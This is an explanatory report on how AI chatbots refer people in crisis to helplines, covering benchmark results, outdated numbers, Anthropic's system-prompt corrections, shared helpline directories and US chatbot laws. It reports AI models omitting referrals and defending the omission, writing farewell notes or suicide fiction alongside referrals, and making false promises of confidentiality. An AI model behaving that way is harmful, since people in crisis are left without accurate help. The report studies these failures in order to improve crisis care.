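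The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Replies written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, 70.3% on providing resources and 46.0% on de-escalation.

Across all models and runs, the model met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), it then missed at least one resource action that the clinicians had specified. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. Clinicians' marks on the sample gave nearly the same overall rate as the AI judges' did.

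The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete cases more closely, because a reply that misses one action may still offer help. In 18% of the cases, the final reply offered no route to human help, and in 5.5%, no reply did. In 21% of the longer conversations, the model offered a route earlier and then dropped it. Most of the other cases gave incomplete or generic guidance. If the 200 cases are typical, about 6% of all conversations in which a model recognised the crisis ended with a reply that offered no route to human help.

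The models' omissions may reflect a preference rather than simple forgetting. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models a reply that met a criterion and one that failed it, and asked which was the better message. The models usually preferred the reply that failed, even though they could identify the one that met the criterion when told what the criterion was. In 39.4% of their explanations about resources, they explicitly defended leaving the action out. A shorter referral may sometimes be better, and the researchers leave that question to clinicians. Longer replies tended to score higher. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, which is a lot to read in a crisis, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh.

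The resource criteria are based on US crisis services. A model that gave everyone 988 could score well on them, so the 35.3% doesn't measure how often someone in Ireland would get a suitable referral. The method could work elsewhere if local clinicians rewrote the criteria and someone checked the phone numbers.

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots through an API, with no system prompt. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time, and 99.8% of first referrals named a specific resource. This looks much better than the DistressBench result, but every script opened with a plain statement of suicidal thoughts, and any named resource counted. The DistressBench conversations included people who only hinted at their distress, and a model had to take the particular steps each situation called for. Both results can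 be true if models reliably produce a standard referral but often don't adapt it to the person.

### Referrals alongside harmful help

A reply can contain a good referral and still do harm. In an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce tested 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026, using 157 simulated users. Newer models connected users to human support more often than older ones and almost never endorsed suicide. But they would still write fiction that appeared to be about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same response, so a model might urge someone to seek support while supplying the material they had asked for.

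This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to give the harmful material with no referral. But it means the number of referrals can rise while the danger remains. Transluce also found that, apart from the banners listing resources, the companies' own apps were not generally safer than the same models used through an API.

### What people do with a referral

Many people who receive a referral don't use it. Nepal and colleagues, citing a 2023 trial of Google adverts, write that only a minority of people call a crisis line that appears when they search about suicide. They add that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write that referrals from search pages largely fail to get people to use helplines, and that uptake is low when a hotline appears without regard to context.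 These statements summarise research on other technologies, so someone who has been talking to a chatbot for an hour may respond differently.

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. About a third had chosen AI because they feared other people's judgement, and about a third because they had no professional or peer to turn to at the time. A generic suggestion to talk to someone close can be useless to someone with no one else to turn to. For example, one respondent's crisis was about a boyfriend who was also their only source of support.

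The survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis and recruited them through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so it probably missed many people who ring a helpline first. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts. Some people clearly follow chatbots' referrals, since more of them now contact the Irish messaging service described earlier. But nobody knows how many people received the same referral and did nothing.

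None of these studies compared a specific number with a general instruction, which is the comparison needed to set the threshold. If people ignored both equally often, *B*, *H* and *D* would all shrink by the same factor and the threshold would stay at 0.87. If they ignored general instructions much more often, *D* would fall relative to *B* and *H*. At *D* = 0.2 the threshold is 0.73, and the chatbot that was right 82% of the time should answer after all. A trial could settle this by randomly giving users in the same country either a checked number or a general instruction and recording how many made contact.

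A chatbot's response to a refusal may matter as much as its first referral. In the scripted conversations, the user refused help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Persistence alone isn't obviously better, though, since Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies to refusals, while the Claude models asked in at least 90%.

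### Who has to do the work

The main objection to deferral is that it gives the hardest task to the person least able to do it. Mehrotra, a doctor who co-wrote the RAND study of suicide questions, made a similar complaint about hotline referrals in general. He told reporters that doctors have a duty to intervene when a patient is at high risk, whereas chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline (Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide related queries*). With deferral, the person must also find the hotline.

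However, a wrong number also makes work for the person, who has to dial it and realise that it doesn't lead to help before starting to search. With deferral, they at least know from the start that they need to look. The objection is therefore strongest when the chatbot was likely to be right, or when the operator could easily have looked up the number or supplied it. It is weaker for a small local helpline that the model may have seen on one old web page.

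How a chatbot defers also affects how much work the user has to do. If it says "Contact a local crisis service", the user has to find one, but if it links to the list for their country, they only have to choose a service and call. People asking about rules often have more time and can call an agency during office hours, but they may not see any need to check the answer, as with New York's MyCity chatbot.

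Ajmani and colleagues, who also interviewed 16 mental health experts, argue that a chatbot should leave a person in crisis better prepared to take a positive step, especially towards other people. A chatbot without a reliable number can still do some of this by asking where the person is, helping them look for a service and finding out what makes calling difficult. When users refused in tests by Nepal and colleagues, 8,818 of the chatbots' replies urged them to seek outside help, but only 173 of those replies asked what was stopping them.

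## What companies' documents and laws show about current practice

AI companies combine several of these strategies in their apps. Their system prompts, test reports and help pages show which measures they have chosen and sometimes why, but rarely whether the measures work. For example, a company can publish an instruction to give the current helpline without checking how often its chatbot follows it.

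Most of the available evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic. It is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* by Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks how those prompts change.

### The NEDA line in Claude's system prompt

In the latest of the three Claude Opus 5 system prompts in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to share the most accurate and up-to-date resources. For example, Claude should recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, "because NEDA has been permanently disconnected". NEDA closed its helpline in 2023, and Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026, so the training data probably includes three years of text written after the closure.

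Anthropic first added the line in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. It explained why in the model's system card, a document describing how the company tested the model before release. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 "frequently referred users" to the closed helpline. The model's stated cutoff was two years after the closure, so its training data should have included the news. Anthropic's own experts found the problem by reading test conversations by hand, and the company doesn't say how often "frequently" was. Anthropic has full access to Claude's weights, but the fix it describes is a sentence in the system prompt.

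The earlier versions in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, together with the Opus 5 prompts, show when the line appeared. The table also covers a line saying that Donald Trump is the current US president.

| Prompt date | Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | NEDA line | President line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2026 | Opus 4.5 | End of May 2025 | No | No |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | End of May 2025 | Yes | Yes |
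| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | Start of August 2025 | Yes | No |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | Yes | No |
| 9 November 2026 | Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | Yes | No |

Anthropic doesn't explain why it kept the sentence about NEDA in the Opus 5 prompt. The model may still recommend the closed helpline, because two decades of pages recommending it could outweigh a few years of pages about its closure. Anthropic may also be keeping the sentence as an easy precaution, or as a convenient example of the general rule about current resources. It may simply have carried the sentence over from earlier prompts, though the Opus 5 version does correct a small error in the charity's name.

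The line therefore doesn't prove that Opus 5 would recommend NEDA without it. In the system card for Opus 4.8, an intermediate model, Anthropic says only that it kept the direction. Anyone with API access could test whether Opus 5 still recommends NEDA by asking it for eating disorder support several hundred times, in varied wordings and with no system prompt. If 300 independent runs produced no referral to NEDA, the true error rate for those wordings would probably be below 1%.

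Anthropic treated the line about the president differently. Trump took office four months before Opus 4.6's stated cutoff, so this fact, too, should have been in the training data. Willison explains that without the line, the model would deny that Trump was president, because it had also learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Willison attributes the line's removal from the Opus 4.7 prompt to that model's newer cutoff. The prompt for Sonnet 4.6, which also has a later cutoff than Opus 4.6, already lacked the line in February.

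A newer cutoff could correct who is president but not who took over from NEDA's helpline, because every month adds a huge number of web pages that name the president and very few that name the helpline's replacement. The cutoff doesn't explain everything, though, since Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same stated cutoff and Anthropic gave only Opus 4.6 the two corrections.

### What the correction leaves out

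Anthropic's correction gives the new helpline's name but not its phone number. Claude still has to recall the number or search for it, so the correction can prevent a referral to the wrong organisation but not a wrong number.

The correction also names only an American charity. Anthropic says in the system card that its fix steers the model towards the National Alliance "or other localized eating disorder resources", but the sentence in the prompt doesn't mention local alternatives. Someone in Ireland who describes an eating disorder could therefore get an up-to-date referral to a service in the wrong country.

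The stated reason is also imprecise. NEDA still exists as a charity, and the National Alliance announced in 2023 that it had taken over the old helpline number. A literal reading of the sentence could lead a model to answer that NEDA itself had shut down, or that the old number no longer worked.

Anthropic handles another changing fact more carefully in the same prompt. In a notice, it explains that it suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The notice includes a link to a statement and a warning that things may have changed since. Anthropic tells Claude to look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise to suggest the company's website. The helpline correction has no date, link or instruction to check for later changes.

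Anthropic has also had to correct what its models say about helplines' own rules. Its testers found that Opus 4.6 gave inaccurate information about confidentiality. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 promised unconditional confidentiality, or wrongly described when a helpline would send emergency services, more often than Opus 4.7 did. These mistakes matter because some people avoid helplines for fear of being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026, *AI and Suicide Prevention*). Wrong information could stop someone from calling, or lead them to call without knowing the limits on confidentiality.

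Helplines' confidentiality rules vary too much for one supplied sentence to cover. Anthropic instead tells Claude not to make categorical claims about confidentiality or whether a helpline will involve the authorities. This is a form of deferral, and the company's help page similarly suggests that users ask the helpline about its policy.

### Looking up children's medicine doses

Between 24 July and 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a rule to the Opus 5 prompt about doses of children's medicines. It applies when a user explicitly says that the medicine is for a child and isn't a health professional asking for work. Claude should then follow these steps:

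1. If the user has given neither the child's age nor weight, ask for both.
2. If a doctor prescribed the medicine, defer to the dose on the prescription label and suggest a pharmacist for any questions.
3. If web search is available, find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, such as the one in DailyMed, a US government database.
4. If search is unavailable or doesn't find the label, give no number from memory, and point the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

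If Claude finds the label but the label gives no dose for a child of that age or weight, Claude should say so and refer the user to a doctor or pharmacist.

This rule combines retrieval and deferral in a fixed order, so the model doesn't have to judge whether it remembers the dose correctly. Most parents can also follow the deferral easily because they probably have the medicine's packaging nearby, but someone looking for a crisis line has no equivalent to read.

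The rule's literal wording doesn't cover a parent who asks about a dose for someone weighing 12 kilograms without mentioning a child. DailyMed covers products sold in the United States, so a British parent needs a different official source. Claude can use one, because Anthropic offers DailyMed only as an example.

The published prompt contains no such rule for helpline numbers. Anthropic tells Claude in general terms to say when its knowledge may be out of date and direct the user to web search. It also says Claude can offer resources directly when someone is clearly in crisis. Under these instructions, Claude may give a crisis number from memory but not an infant's dose of ibuprofen.

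Anthropic may have stricter instructions that it doesn't publish. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), the model Fable 5.1 describes blocks of text, including guidelines for web search, that are missing from the published prompt. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Willison also found that it had information about a tool for ending conversations that the published text no longer mentions.

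Anthropic uses a third approach for questions about illegal drugs. In Fable 5.1's prompt, it instructs Claude to give life-saving information, such as the signs of an overdose, but not specific doses. Claude can instead refer people to the harm-reduction websites DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki. Willison checked every earlier Claude prompt on record and found no addresses outside Anthropic's own sites. Anthropic now has to keep checking the three addresses, because websites, like phone numbers, can stop working or change owners.

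### Products the prompts do not reach

All these instructions apply only to Anthropic's own apps and not to the Claude API, according to the company's *System prompts*. A diet app built on Opus 4.6, which often recommended NEDA, would therefore have run without the sentence that corrects this. Anthropic urged developers, especially those working on diet and fitness, to make similar changes to their own system prompts, but it doesn't report how many did.

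Anthropic's tests suggest that instructions can make a large difference in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often Anthropic judged a model's behaviour appropriate, first through the API with no system prompt and then in the Claude app.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 58% (± 14) | 78% (± 12) |
| Opus 4.7 | 44% (± 14) | 72% (± 13) |
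| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (± 13) | 82% (± 11) |

The margins of error are wide, but all three models did better in the app. This fits the differences Cantor and colleagues found between apps and APIs. The scores cover the model's overall behaviour, including whether it asks useful questions and avoids giving dangerous details, so they don't show how often a helpline number was current or suited the user's country.

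Anthropic also relies on prompt changes for other problems of this kind. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that some responses about suicide and self-harm had worsened and that prompt updates largely fixed this. Each developer who uses the API has to add such a correction themselves if it exists only in the prompt.

### Helpline banners and the ThroughLine directory

Claude's app can also show helplines that the model itself didn't choose. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, the app displays a banner with helplines from ThroughLine's directory, selected based on the user's location. Anthropic's examples include 988 in the United States and Canada, Samaritans in the UK and Life Link in Japan.

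As with a fixed message, the model doesn't write the number. The user also doesn't have to ask for help. But the banner appears only if the classifier detects the danger, and it shows the right helpline only if the app has the user's correct location.

According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner won't appear again for about two hours after a user has seen it. If someone dismisses it while discussing a story and mentions their own suicidal thoughts half an hour later, any new referral will have to come from Claude's written reply. Anthropic's help page permanently links to the directory and to a safety-planning tool from Koko, a non-profit.

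An outside test gives some evidence that Claude's crisis features work. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude showed resources that included an option to call or text 988 from the app, so a distressed person wouldn't have to copy the number. But 988 is the easiest number to get right, and the test doesn't show what someone in a smaller country would see.

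ChatGPT also shows local helplines from ThroughLine's directory. On its website, ThroughLine advertises more than 1,500 verified services in over 170 countries and describes them as "maintained daily". This could mean that staff check every entry each day, or only that someone works on the directory each day.

The difference affects how many entries are likely to be out of date. If staff checked 50 of 1,500 entries a day, they would reach each one every 30 days. At five a day, they would need 300 days. For short intervals, the average share of outdated entries is roughly

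λ*T*/2,

where λ is the yearly rate of change and *T* is the time between checks in years. At the 5% rate assumed earlier, about 3 entries would be out of date on average with 50 checks a day, and about 30 with five. Both schedules would fit the phrase "maintained daily". ThroughLine could settle the question by publishing the date of the last check beside each helpline.

ThroughLine sells its directory to platforms and other organisations as an API, a web app and a widget for their own sites. It doesn't publish what AI companies pay. People looking for help can use the directory for free. Someone who reaches a dead number may never report it, so ThroughLine and the AI company might not learn of the mistake.

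When several chatbots share one directory, a correction can reach them all at once, and small operators don't each have to ring hundreds of helplines. But an error, an outage or the end of a contract can also affect them all, and a helpline missing from the directory could become hard to find through any of them.

A second chatbot is less useful as a check on the first if both use the same directory. If 2% of the entries in each directory were wrong, two chatbots sharing one would both be wrong about a given service once in 50 cases, compared with once in 2,500 if they used separate directories with independent errors. Real directories are often copied from the same old web pages, so their errors wouldn't be fully independent, but sharing one still removes much of the protection. An operator can reduce the risk by storing a dated copy of the directory for use during outages and separately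 testing the numbers its chatbot shows most often.

### What other companies have disclosed

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, has compared how companies respond to suicide and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz's primer for its March 2026 workshop summarises what the companies had made public by February.

| Company | Published approach |
|---|---|
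| Google (Gemini) | Redirects likely self-harm prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| Meta (Llama) | Provides a safety model that labels self-harm content, and leaves blocking and banners to developers |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Responds with empathy, grounding exercises and access to crisis hotlines |
| xAI (Grok) | Shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | Does not mention self-harm in its terms of use |

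Meta's entry concerns its open models, which other companies build into their own products. Developers who use Llama have to switch on the safeguards and provide the helplines themselves. The Meta AI app, where Hart received resources for Florida while in London, is a separate product.

Google's public statements are more about offering crisis support than about keeping it accurate. Axios quotes the company as saying it has for years helped people find high-quality information and crisis support. That describes a long-standing aim but doesn't cover how often Gemini shows a working local number.

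Character.AI said in October 2024 that it had introduced a pop-up, triggered by certain phrases about suicide or self-harm, that directed users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The lifeline had dropped that name more than two years earlier. Character.AI may have changed the message since then.

Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce sample chatbot replies that differ widely in how they refer people. One lists 988 for the United States and Canada, 111 for the UK, and several US services, then links to ThroughLine's public directory for everyone else. In another, the chatbot refuses to help and gives only a link to the International Association for Suicide Prevention.

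Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected people at risk of suicide directly to human support or alerted the police. At that point, these products went no further than a referral, so a wrong number could leave someone without help. Clinicians sometimes use a "warm handoff", personally connecting a patient to the next service. The primer cites research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

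The primer lists six questions that AI companies have not agreed on, such as how to recognise suicidal thoughts and when to involve other services. None of the six is about how to keep helpline details current or match them to the user's country. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published in June, identifies six common types of response. It also raises the problem of users who would rather keep talking to the AI than accept a referral. Both documents draw on discussions with the companies, which makes them good sources on current practice, but neither tests it independently.

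### What the laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notice that refers them to crisis services, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line.

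Operators must also publish details of the protocol. This may be why Anthropic has published a short protocol on suicide and self-harm, though the document cites no law. It lists 988 and the Crisis Text Line for users in the United States and ThroughLine's directory for everyone else.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to crisis services. The law gives 988 and a crisis text line as examples and also allows "other appropriate crisis services".

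Neither law expressly requires the number to be current or to suit the user's location, and neither sets a schedule for checking numbers or a duty to test them. A court might still decide that a number that no longer works doesn't count as a referral to a crisis service, and the word "appropriate" in New York's law could support the same argument about a helpline in the wrong country. These arguments would help less when a number still connects but has lost a service, as 988 did when its LGBTQ+ option closed.

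An operator could also satisfy both laws with a notice that shows 988 to every user. That number would be right for users in California and New York, but the same product may have users in Ireland or Japan, whom these laws were not written to protect.

From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The total will show how often notices appeared, but not whether the helpline numbers in them worked. The state would learn more if operators also had to report when they last checked each number and how many didn't work.

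Both laws focus on AI companions, so they may not cover every product that someone turns to in a crisis. SB 243 exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. A studio whose character can talk about anything may have to provide crisis referrals, even if the studio never intended the character to offer support. Customer service bots are also exempt, although Amazon's shopping assistant gave a wrong crisis number when Futurism tested it.

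Other states, including Washington and Oregon, passed chatbot laws in 2026 that also deal with users at risk of suicide. The laws differ in their definitions and duties, so an operator needs to check the current text of each one for any requirements about the helpline itself. Partnership on AI warns that rules in different places may contradict one another or lack supporting evidence.
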